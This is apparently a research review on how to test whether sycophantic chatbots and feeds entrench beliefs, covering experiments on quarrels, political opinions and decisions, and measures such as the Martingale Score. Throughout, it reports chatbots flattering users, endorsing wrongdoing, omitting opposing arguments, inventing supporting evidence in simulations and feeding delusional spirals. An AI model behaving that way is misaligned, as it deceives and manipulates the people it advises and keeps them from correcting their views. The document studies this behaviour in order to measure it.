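In a later study, 793 people asked a custom chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Half got a version told to give the most relevant answer, and the others got one told to give a balanced answer. The second group ended up with a more positive view, averaging 3.98 against 3.40, and found the answers just as useful and relevant. Leung and Urminsky interpret this as more belief updating, but by their description people rated their beliefs only after the reply. If the average had been 3.9 beforehand, the version told to give the most relevant answer would have lowered it by 0.50, while the balanced version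 would have raised it by only 0.08.

Users may not be able to correct the problem themselves. In a small study of 130 people, a second search did not weaken the link between initial and final beliefs. Among 431 people, asking them beforehand to consider what the opposite search would have told them reduced the gap between those who searched for benefits and those who searched for risks from 1.67 to 0.87 points.

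The most likely reason these results differ from those on YouTube is that the topics were different. Leung and Urminsky expect the effect only where new information can change people's beliefs, and most people hold their views on caffeine less firmly than their views on gun control. An evaluator who tests only divisive political issues may therefore be choosing the topics where there is the least change to suppress.

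### Why a trial might find nothing

The simplest explanation for the null results on attitudes is that feeds don't entrench beliefs. To support it, a trial needs a comparison group in which a reasonable number of people changed their minds, and an exposed group in which just as many did. If $s$ is the share of a group that makes a lasting change, the proportion of natural change that the system prevented is

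$$P = 1 - \frac{s_{\text{exposed}}}{s_{\text{comparison}}}$$

If 4 per cent of the comparison group and 3 per cent of the exposed group change, the system has prevented a quarter of the natural change. If nobody in the comparison group changes, $P$ is undefined, and the trial can't test for entrenchment however many people took part. A report of "no effect" should therefore include the rate of change in the comparison group and the range of $P$ consistent with the data.

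The trial may also have been too short. $P$ might be substantial from the first week, but it would affect very few people at first and more as natural changes accumulated in the comparison group. Surveys after three months, a year and two years would show whether a gap was opening.

Earlier exposure is harder to rule out. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't capture the effects of the years people had already spent on Facebook. If the feed had settled someone's politics by 2016, showing them fewer like-minded posts in 2020 might make no difference. The researchers also raise the possibility that showing people more like-minded content would increase polarization more than showing them less would reduce it.

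There was no sign that the effect depended on how long someone had been a member, which counts against this explanation. But this check was exploratory, and even the newest participants had used the ordinary feed before the trial began. A trial that randomly assigned people on the day they joined would be much more informative.

Finally, an average can hide people who would have changed in opposite directions. The Facebook study partly avoids this problem because it scored several attitudes by how closely they matched the person's own side. If a liberal and a conservative had both softened their views, both would have lowered the average. But a person who softened and another who hardened would still cancel out.

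Researchers could look for such cases in the project's archived data, wherever the surveys repeated a question. With about 11,700 people in each group, and answers as noisy as those on abortion, they could detect lasting change in an extra 1.2 per cent of people. That would be enough to reveal a surge of delayed changes of mind, but not the ordinary change over three months, which is about 0.2 per cent at the rate for the abortion question.

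### A checklist for a holdout study

In a holdout study, an operator withholds a feature from a random group of users, or gives them a neutral version, while everyone else gets the feature as usual. This also avoids an ethical difficulty that Nyhan and colleagues faced: they chose to reduce like-minded content partly because increasing it might have done harm. A holdout study of entrenchment should meet these conditions:

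1. Assign people at random when they join, and keep them in the same group for at least a year, preferably two. Don't give the holdout group the feature before the last survey.
2. Specify what the holdout group gets instead, and record what both groups read elsewhere. If people in the holdout group move to a rival feed that works the same way, the study will underestimate the effect.
3. Include some questions on which people are already changing their minds, and confirm this in a pilot survey.
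4. Interview people at least three times, since two interviews can't separate a lasting change from a wobble. Repeat a few questions within one sitting to estimate how many answers are simply wrong.
5. Leave some people in each group out of the surveys until the end. *Monitoring Attitudes Over Time* (2025) warns that repeated interviews may themselves change attitudes by making people reflect on the topics. That could loosen the beliefs that the feature would otherwise have held in place.
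6. Register the main measures in advance. They should include the share of lasting changers in each group and the slope of final beliefs on initial ones, as well as the average.
7. Base the sample size on the number of lasting changes expected, which may mean tens of thousands of people. If the operator assigns users in blocks, the analysis has to allow for that. Spotify had already sorted all its users into ten thousand standing blocks, and the people in the podcast trial came from 180 of them. Everyone in a block had also been through the same earlier experiments.
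8. Keep surveying people who stop using the product. Someone who has lost interest in a subject may also stop opening the app that keeps showing it to them, and an analysis of active users alone would lose exactly the people who changed.

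## Testing whether agreeable chatbots keep people from changing their minds

Researchers studying chatbots can choose topics on which people change their minds quickly. Few adults revise their view of abortion within two years, but someone who quarrels with a sister may feel entirely in the right on Monday and apologise by Friday. A chatbot that agrees with them on Monday could prevent the apology. Whether an experiment can detect this depends mostly on what the comparison group got instead of the agreeable chatbot.

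### Quarrels and apologies

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, reports three experiments about quarrels, involving 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as the poster in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a single reply that either endorsed or condemned what they had done. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or condemned their behavior. Participants in all three experiments then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends.

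The table gives the average rating after an endorsing reply minus the average after a condemning one, with the change as a percentage in brackets.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
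| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the setting closest to ordinary use. Neither the style of the reply nor the label measurably changed these two ratings. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received a condemning reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received an endorsing one.

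But neither group got a neutral reply, so the experiments can't show which kind of reply made the difference. Suppose 75 per cent of people would have apologised without AI. Then the endorsing replies prevented a third of those apologies, and the condemning replies had no effect. If only 50 per cent would have apologised, the endorsing replies had no effect, and the condemning replies produced all the extra apologies. The results fit either explanation, or a mix of the two. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral condition, and add that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

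One later result suggests that the condemning replies produced part of the effect. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one among 1,099 people discussing conflicts. After one conversation, the sycophantic chatbot's users didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral chatbot's users did. This isn't conclusive, because someone can see the other side and still not apologise.

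If Cheng and colleagues had also asked people before the chat how right they felt, they could have detected a rise in that feeling even without a control group. They would still have needed a control group to tell whether the chatbot prevented apologies, because people who didn't apologise might not have done so anyway.

The timing of the baseline also matters, because some people have already begun to change their minds by the time they consult the chatbot. In the paper's example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you". If this reassurance made the user feel more in the right again, researchers could detect the shift by comparing it with a static baseline recorded at that moment. But if they had recorded the baseline a day earlier, while the user still felt sure of themselves, the user's view would seem not to have changed.

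### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, measured both what people thought and how certain they were. Their three experiments had 3,285 participants and covered gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 people had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group's chatbot was told to validate their views on gun control, and another's was told to question them. A third group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions. The control group talked to GPT-4o about owning dogs and cats.

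*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbots made people's opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeing chatbots reduced extremity by 2.28 points and also lowered certainty.

A static baseline can detect all these changes if someone recorded certainty at the start. But a penalty on the absolute change in extremity would be nearly as large for the disagreeing chatbot as for the validating one.

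The experiments are much less informative about prevented change, since hardly anyone in the control group would reconsider gun control during a few minutes' conversation about pets. The disagreeing chatbot shows that some opinions could have softened. People who talked to the validating chatbot ended up about 5 points more extreme than people who talked to the disagreeing one, and nearly half of that gap came from opinions softening in the second group. But the second group's chatbot challenged them, which is a stronger influence than most people would otherwise have met.

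The third experiment separated the effect of validation from that of information. Some chatbots gave facts supporting their side, while others only validated people's views or only disagreed with them. People who talked to a validating chatbot ended up more extreme than those who talked to a disagreeing one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. One-sided facts seem to have changed people's opinions, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that people felt equally right whether the chatbot's tone was warm or machine-like.

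Evaluators can't rely on users to notice the slant. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people considered the validating chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased. Participants in the quarrel experiments often called the endorsing chatbot "objective" or "fair". Those who thought their adviser was more objective were more affected by its endorsement.

### Using an ordinary chatbot as the control

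An ordinary chatbot with no special instructions isn't a neutral control, because it also influences people and researchers can't assume in which direction. It does have the advantages that it costs little and keeps the time spent chatting the same in both groups.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as how much of three dollars to send to a stranger, or how to divide money between a savings account and a stock fund. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide straight away, chat with an ordinary chatbot first, or chat first with a version instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chats lasted between two and a half and four minutes.

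The main measure was the gap between the final choices of people who had initially leaned in opposite directions. The gap widens if a chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already leaned, and narrows if it moves them away from it. Like the slope that Leung and Urminsky used for search, the gap shows how much of people's initial difference remains.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62 per cent of the considerations it raised favoured the side the person already leaned towards. It still narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat, although 82.3 per cent of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected AI advice to widen it. The more sycophantic version narrowed the gap less than the ordinary one, but it didn't leave people measurably further apart than no chat (p = 0.34).

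The no-chat group shows that the ordinary chatbot brought people closer together and the sycophantic one mostly failed to. Without that group, the study would have found only that extra sycophancy left people further apart, and readers would probably have concluded that the sycophantic chatbot pushed people towards extremes. The missing benefit matters to someone choosing between the two chatbots, but it isn't entrenchment, because these people would have been no closer together without any chatbot.

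Comparing an ordinary chatbot with a validating one can also miss a real effect. If each prevented half the revisions people would otherwise have made, the comparison would show no difference.

Experiments with ordinary chatbots have had mixed results so far. Rathje and colleagues found that GPT-4o without instructions didn't significantly increase how extreme people's views were. In Batista and Griffiths' rule-finding task, far fewer people ended up with the right answer after using an unmodified chatbot than after seeing unslanted examples. The effect probably depends on whether the chatbot has useful information and shares it. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people moved further from their initial leaning when the chatbot stated more objective facts and gave a larger share of opposing arguments.

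They also suggest that people who expect flattery discount it. A user who knows that a chatbot calls every plan sensible learns little from the praise, but may still learn something from the arguments. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than others did. If they are right, an unexpected increase in sycophancy would do more harm than a level that users are used to.

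An increase of this kind occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and then withdrew it because the model had become too sycophantic. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that OpenAI admitted that it had focused too heavily on short-term user feedback during training. Participants in the quarrel experiments would have given similar feedback, since they rated endorsing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more willing to use the endorsing chatbot again. The episode also means that "ordinary GPT-4o" was not a fixed control. Two studies that used it a few weeks apart could have had quite different comparison groups, so the report of any such trial should state the exact model version and instructions.

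People don't always want more agreement. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot on a personal problem, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Both findings could be right if existing products are already about as agreeable as users like, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest.

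Their study also includes a case where confidence rose without entrenchment. The ordinary chatbot made people more confident that they had decided well, even as it moved them away from their initial leaning. On tasks with a correct answer, it also improved their accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

These decisions were unusual, however, because participants had only just formed their leanings and had no history of defending them. The no-chat group then decided immediately, and nobody had time to sleep on it or ask a friend, as someone making a real decision without AI might. The experiment is good evidence that an agreeable chatbot doesn't necessarily strengthen a new leaning, but it can't show whether months of agreement would keep someone from revising an old one.

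### Following people for weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues followed people for longer. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no AI, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the person's behaviour was questionable, so that uncritical support could do harm.

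Language models tend to validate people even without being told to, so the researchers made their neutral chatbot in two steps. The model wrote a reply, and a second step removed any affirming language. This makes the neutral condition a better control than an ordinary chatbot for isolating the effect of affirmation, although few people use anything like it.

Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging chatbot, but no more certain than users of the neutral one. Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. Intellectual humility, measured before and after, was also about the same with the sycophantic chatbot as with the neutral one. If sycophancy steadily made most people surer of themselves, these results should have shown some sign of it.

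The study still doesn't test whether views lasted longer, because it didn't follow any one belief over the three weeks. Participants picked a topic from a list at each session, so someone might discuss a friendship on Tuesday and their sleep on Thursday, and their certainty ratings concerned only that day's conversation. The no-AI group filled in only the first and last surveys, so its certainty can't be compared with the other participants' session by session.

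Some evidence suggests that a chatbot's agreement might affect whom people consult. In a separate study of 592 people, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly than users of the neutral one that they had already discussed their problem enough. They also expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand. Over the three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from those close to them, and reported being slightly less satisfied with their social life than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

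Friends and relatives often object to a person's views. If the person turns to a chatbot instead of asking them, they could hear fewer objections and so keep a view they might otherwise have changed, even if the chatbot's own replies had no effect on it. The evidence doesn't show this, since users of the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with other people as users of the neutral one. Researchers could ask participants in a future trial whether they still discussed their problems with anyone, and what those people said.

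Few studies of sycophancy last as long as three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues say theirs provides the first longitudinal experimental evidence of how it affects users, and they cite trials of similar length on emotional well-being. Three weeks is a short time for political opinions to change, but many quarrels end within that time.

A trial on quarrels would also need far fewer people than one on abortion. Suppose 40 per cent of people who have just quarrelled with someone would apologise within three weeks, and an agreeable chatbot reduces this to 30 per cent. The sample-size formula used for turnover gives about 360 people per group, close to the roughly 340 that Ibrahim and colleagues had. Both percentages are guesses, and a smaller effect would need a larger trial.

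The researchers would recruit people soon after a quarrel and randomly give them an agreeable chatbot, a neutral one or none. Every week they would ask about the quarrel, including whether anyone had apologized. The group without a chatbot would have to answer the same questions on the same days, because being asked about an apology every week might prompt one. Asking the other person in the quarrel would also help, since they may remember the apology differently.

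### Scoring the chatbot without the user

Most tests of sycophancy involve no users. Researchers send a model a set of messages and score its replies. This costs little and lets them compare many models, but the scores are easy to misread.

The most widely quoted figure from Cheng and colleagues is that 11 models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than humans did. This figure is a difference in percentage points. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the person's action 39 per cent of the time. The models averaged about 87 per cent, which is 48 points higher and more than twice the human rate. A relative increase of 49 per cent would have put them at about 58 per cent. The Decoder reports that the models ranged from 38 to 55 points above the human rate. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer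 in 51 per cent of cases. The human baseline was zero because the posts were chosen for that judgement.

These rates exclude replies that didn't clearly take a side. For the typical model, only 885 of the general advice requests got a reply that counted. On a third set of 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, models endorsed the act in 47 per cent of the replies that counted, but the typical model had only 1,432 such replies. That means it explicitly endorsed the act in roughly one in ten of all the statements. If a model became vaguer, its score could improve or worsen even if its remaining clear replies stayed the same.

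Conlon and Schwardmann's test avoids the need for a human baseline. They sent each chatbot the same question twice, once from a user leaning one way and once from a user leaning the other way, and checked which arguments appeared in the replies. An impartial adviser would raise the same arguments both times. They applied the same scoring to the full conversations in their experiment, and the regression they report implies these averages:

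| Chatbot | Chance of raising a given argument for the user's leaning | Chance of raising a given argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 26% |
| Instructed to be more sycophantic | 45% | 15% |

The paper describes the ordinary chatbot's bias as 29 percentage points, but that figure adds the shift in arguments on one side to the shift on the other. For any single argument, the difference is about 14 points. The instruction to be more sycophantic worked mainly by omission, adding about 5 points to supporting arguments and taking about 10 from opposing ones. A scorer who looked only for flattery or false statements would not notice that opposing arguments had been left out.

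Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average of these, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine frontier models on advice, moral judgment and debate. Giving the models information about the user made their replies more emotionally aligned with that user, but the effect on the independence of their judgment depended on the model's role. Results from anonymous messages may therefore be misleading about an assistant that remembers its user.

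Other tests challenge the model's answer and count how often the model changes it. Iyer describes one called SycEval, which used older models and found what it called sycophantic behaviour in 58 per cent of interactions. That total includes "progressive" cases, where the user was right and the model corrected itself, and "regressive" ones, where the model adopted the user's mistake. Simply telling a model that it was wrong produced the most progressive cases, while citing an authoritative-looking source produced the most regressive ones. This report counts only the regressive cases as sycophancy, so the 58 per cent figure shows little about harm.

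Researchers can also have people rate the chatbots. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) asks for ratings of uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People rated chatbots built to be highly sycophantic as far more sycophantic overall than less sycophantic ones (d = 2.32). The difference in excitement was much smaller (d = 0.46), so an evaluator who relied on enthusiastic language would miss most of the sycophancy.

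Short test messages may not resemble the most worrying conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined long, real conversations in which users had developed delusions. The chatbots told users in more than a third of their messages that the users or their ideas had grand significance, and sometimes dismissed evidence against those ideas. Because the logs come from people who had already developed delusions, they can't show how common such conversations are, or whether those people would have recovered sooner without the chatbot.

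Little is known about how well a model's score predicts its effect on people. Conlon and Schwardmann found some evidence of a link, in that people moved less from their initial leaning on decisions where the chatbot's first reply was more supportive. But the chatbot raised mostly supporting considerations on 28 of the 30 decisions and still brought people closer together on average. The score can therefore help rank situations by risk, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot keeps people from changing their minds. That also depends on what they already knew, how much they discount praise and whom else they ask.

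### When agreement is the right response

Some validation helps people. In an experiment by Li and Shih with more than 1,200 participants, described in UCLA Anderson Review, people who talked to an empathetic chatbot felt less angry than those whose chatbot didn't acknowledge their emotions. A chatbot can acknowledge that someone is hurt without agreeing that they were right. This might help them reconsider, since calm people may listen better. However, Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence that flattery and validation made critical information easier to accept.

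Agreeing with someone's judgment can also be right because it stops them from changing their mind, as with the person kept sceptical of a scam. For example, a woman quarrelling with her brother, who gambles, might have given in and lent him money if a chatbot hadn't told her that refusing was reasonable. A test that uses a natural-change baseline would count her case the same way as one in which a chatbot's agreement kept someone from apologising.

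The imagined disputes in the quarrel experiments couldn't have included her, because Cheng and colleagues chose only cases in which the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. A trial could include both kinds of case, with outside judges deciding beforehand who was right, and report separately for each how often the chatbot kept people from changing their minds. A sycophantic chatbot would tend to do this in both kinds of case, while a good adviser would do it mainly for people who had been right.

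## Checking belief change against the evidence a person received

A natural-change baseline counts every change of mind that an assistant prevents, even one that would have been a mistake. The main alternative is to check whether the person's belief changed as much as their evidence warranted. This check doesn't require estimating what they would have thought without the assistant, and it doesn't penalize an assistant for keeping someone's belief in place with good arguments.

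Bayes' rule is the usual standard for how much evidence should change a belief. It multiplies the odds on a claim by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone with a credence of 0.80 has odds of 4 to 1. If they read a report that is twice as likely to appear if the claim is false as if it is true, their odds should fall to 2 to 1 and their credence to 0.67.

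Researchers who control the evidence can compare the Bayesian step with the one people actually take. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses this method for people who watch an AI system get tasks right or wrong. It regresses people's actual steps on the Bayesian ones, so a slope of 1 is rational and a lower slope means people respond too little. Outside the laboratory, nobody has a full record of what a person read or how strong each piece of evidence was. Two tests avoid this problem by using only the person's credences over time.

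### Predictable drift

A rational person can't expect their own credence to rise. If they expected to be at 0.85 next week, they would already have reason to be at 0.85 now. Their average expected change is therefore zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[b_{t+1} \mid b_t] = b_t$$

A sequence with this property is a *martingale*. The credence can still move a long way. Someone at 0.80 might have a two in three chance of rising to 0.90 and a one in three chance of dropping to 0.60, which averages 0.80. Average drift in the direction a person already leans is a warning sign. Suppose that, across many claims, people who start at 0.80 end at 0.88 on average after talking to a chatbot, while those who start at 0.20 end at 0.12. The Martingale Score is the slope from regressing the changes in credence on the starting credences. Here it is about 0.27 instead of 0.

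He, Qiu and colleagues proposed the score in *Martingale Score* and measured it in six language models, not in people. The models reasoned about forecasting questions, opinions from a Reddit debating forum, and whether a conference should accept a paper. Another model read the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed at each step. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had positive scores. The average was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. At a score of 0.103, a model whose belief began at 0.80 would move about 0.03 further upwards per step than one whose belief began at 0.50.

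On forecasting questions, scores further from zero were associated with less accurate predictions, which supports the measure. But all three negative scores came from models told to stick to their initial view, where the score should have been highest. He, Qiu and colleagues leave its use on sycophancy and recommender systems to future work, so there is little evidence yet of how well it would work on a chatbot's users.

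Noisy answers are a particular problem in surveys because a person who happens to give too high a rating at first will probably give a lower one next time, which looks like a change of mind. Suppose people's true credences have a standard deviation of 0.20, and each answer has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.10. A true score of +0.10 would show up as −0.12, so entrenchment would look like overreaction. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, corrected for this bias when they tested five language models on choosing laboratory experiments. The models still overreacted to new data, so entrenchment may depend on whether a model is receiving results or only reasoning.

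The score also needs many different claims. If a hundred people with different views on one claim all read a conclusive proof, they all end at 1, and the score is −1 even though everyone was rational. The slope in Leung and Urminsky's caffeine study equals the Martingale Score plus 1, but it covers a single topic, so it can't show that either group updated irrationally.

### Movement and uncertainty

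Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, compare how much people's beliefs move with how much certainty they gain. They define movement as the sum of squared changes in credence, and uncertainty as $b(1-b)$, which is 0.25 at a credence of 0.50 and zero at 0 or 1. For a rational person, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty:

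$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (b_{t+1}-b_t)^2\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[b_{\text{start}}(1-b_{\text{start}}) - b_{\text{end}}(1-b_{\text{end}})\big]$$

If 80 per cent of the claims that people rate at 0.80 turn out to be true, credence rises by 0.20 when a claim proves true and falls by 0.80 when it proves false. The squared changes are 0.04 and 0.64, so the average is $0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.16$. Uncertainty also falls by 0.16, from $0.8 \times 0.2$ to zero.

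Now suppose a chatbot always raises people's confidence from 0.80 to 0.95. Movement is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$, but uncertainty falls from 0.16 to 0.0475, a drop of 0.1125. Movement is therefore only a fifth of what it should be, given the drop in uncertainty. If the evidence had been fair, some of these people would have met a serious objection. For example, if 80 per cent of them had risen to 0.95 and the rest had dropped to 0.20, movement and the drop in uncertainty would both have averaged 0.09.

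An evaluator can't apply the test to one person. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless they make a gaffe. Each day without one should raise an observer's credence slightly, so a steady climb can be rational. Across many elections, gaffes would produce some sudden drops. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin advise using the test only when total movement across the data is at least 3. At 0.0225 per person, that would take about 134 people. If the chatbot raised each person's credence in five equal steps instead of one, movement per person would be 0.0045, and the evaluator would need about 670 people.

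The test also misses errors in any belief change that starts from 0.50. If a chatbot moves everyone from 0.50 to 0.75, movement and the fall in uncertainty are both 0.0625, although no rational group would always move the same way. The Martingale Score wouldn't help if everyone started at 0.50, because it needs people with different starting beliefs. The average change would show the problem.

Ordinary people don't meet the rational standard. In a dataset of 3,408 volunteers forecasting world events, Augenblick and Rabin found that beliefs moved 20 per cent more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A chatbot that made people respond less to all evidence could therefore bring their total movement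 closer to the rational level while making them underreact even more to strong evidence. An evaluator should compare the excess movement of the chatbot's users with that of a control group as well as with zero.

### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested what happens when people learn from examples chosen to fit their guesses. They asked 557 people to find the rule behind sequences of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, participants stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, an AI agent running GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. The true rule was that all three numbers are even, but 2-4-6 also suggests narrower rules, such as numbers that increase by two.

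The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions of the agent. This table covers four of them:

| How the agent chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers, ignoring the person's guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
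| No instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The fifth agent was instructed to validate people's thinking enthusiastically, and 11.8 per cent of its users found the rule. The unmodified chatbot's results were statistically equivalent to those of the agent that deliberately confirmed guesses. The random list worked better than deliberate contradiction, which suggests that people benefited from examples that didn't depend on their guess, whether or not those examples agreed with it.

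A static penalty on the change in confidence would be ten times as large for the random list as for the unmodified chatbot, because most people who saw random sequences learned that their guesses were wrong.

The evidence has some weaknesses. In the random group, 16.1 per cent of people left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent in the group whose guesses the agent confirmed. But even if a sixth of the random group dropped out and all of them would have failed, about a quarter of the whole group would still have found the rule. The task was also short and abstract, and participants depended on the agent for examples. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) reports that in Wason's original 1960 study, people proposed their own sequences for up to 45 minutes, and 21 of 29 eventually found the rule.

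### Why confirming examples are so convincing

The rational learner that Batista and Griffiths describe becomes too confident because it assumes the examples are drawn from the true rule. Suppose someone thinks a narrow rule and a broad one are equally likely, and the narrow rule covers half as many sequences. Under the narrow rule, each sequence it allows is twice as likely to come up as under the broad rule. Each confirming example therefore doubles the odds on the narrow rule, and five such examples raise the person's confidence in it from 50 to 97 per cent.

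If the broad rule is true, five random examples have only a 1 in 32 chance of all fitting the narrow rule, and a single example that doesn't fit would show that the narrow rule is false. But if the agent picks examples to fit the narrow rule, all five will fit whichever rule is true. They therefore give no information about which is true, and someone who knew how the agent chose them would stay at 50 per cent.

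The movement test would detect this in a large enough group, because movement over the five steps totals about 0.057 while uncertainty falls by 0.221. But an evaluator who pooled everyone's results could miss it. Suppose half the people state the narrow rule and half the broad one, and the agent draws one example at random from whichever rule each person stated. Those who stated the narrow rule raise their credence in it to 67 per cent. Among the others, half see an example that fits the narrow rule and also rise to 67 per cent, while half see one that doesn't fit and drop to zero. Average credence in the narrow rule is still 50 per cent, and movement and the fall in uncertainty both average 0.083.

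The pooled group therefore passes both tests, as expected from Batista and Griffiths' proof that average belief doesn't change. The drift appears only when the evaluator separates people by the rule they stated. In a trial, the evaluator would record what each person told the chatbot and check whether their credence then moved towards it.

The example also shows that how much evidence should change a belief depends on how the source selects it. People seldom know how a chatbot does this, and Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, point out that there is then no single correct Bayesian answer without further assumptions. They had 377 people judge whether the person in a photograph was over 21, before and after an AI recommendation. When the recommendation agreed with someone who was already confident, their credence barely changed, even if they had been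 told how accurate the AI was. People may also discount flattery, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest. The doubling of the odds therefore assumes someone who trusts the examples completely, and real users may change their beliefs much less.

### How ideal reasoners become sure of falsehoods

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated longer conversations. The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian who starts at 50 per cent on a claim that is either true or false. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion, choosing each side with probability equal to her credence in it. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence and reports one. Each piece points to the truth with probability 0.6 and away from it with probability 0.4, so one report shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5.

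With probability $\pi$, the chatbot gives whatever report best supports the opinion the user has just stated, inventing one if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of its two pieces of evidence at random and reports it truthfully. Chandra and colleagues call a spiral "catastrophic" if she ever becomes at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood. To become that sure, she needs twelve more reports for the falsehood than against it.

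They ran 10,000 conversations at each level of $\pi$. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. Their rate was already significantly higher at $\pi = 0.1$, and it reached one half at $\pi = 1$, when the reports only repeat what the user said. A chatbot that invented reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals. The paper roughly estimates $\pi$ at 50 to 70 per cent for real models, based on SycEval. That range is probably too high, since SycEval also counts justified corrections.

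Making the chatbot truthful reduced the spirals but did not eliminate them, because a sycophantic chatbot can still choose which true evidence to report. Under the model's settings, when the user states the falsehood, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of the two true pieces of evidence supports it, and a fully sycophantic chatbot will report that piece. When she states the truth, the chatbot reports evidence for the falsehood only if both pieces support it, a 16 per cent chance. If her credence in the falsehood is $q$, the chance that the next report supports it is $0.16 + 0.48q$. Once she is more than about 71 per cent sure of the falsehood, most of the true reports she gets will support it.

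Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is as they talk. She spiralled much less often than a user who didn't suspect sycophancy, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when $\pi$ was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values of $\pi$, she noticed the sycophancy and stopped trusting the chatbot's reports. Sycophantic chatbots that reported only true facts misled her more often than those that made facts up, perhaps because selective truth is harder to detect.

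These simulations show that spirals don't require irrational users, but they can't show how common spirals are. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) points out that existing models of this kind leave out every influence on the user except the chatbot. A friend who disagreed every week might stop a spiral early. The simulations also concern people who become surer of something, whereas entrenchment can leave credence unchanged. The closest case to entrenchment is the user who realises that her chatbot is highly sycophantic. Her credence stays near 50 per cent and she learns almost nothing, although an impartial chatbot would have led her to the truth.

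### People who meet no new evidence

That user would pass both tests, and so would anyone who stays at 0.80 because they meet no new evidence. Their credence doesn't drift, and movement and the fall in uncertainty are both zero. Augenblick and Rabin say that people who miss or ignore a signal can still satisfy their test. They consider this an advantage in some settings, since a rational person can fail to see something. But for an evaluator studying narrowing, missed evidence is the harm they are trying to detect.

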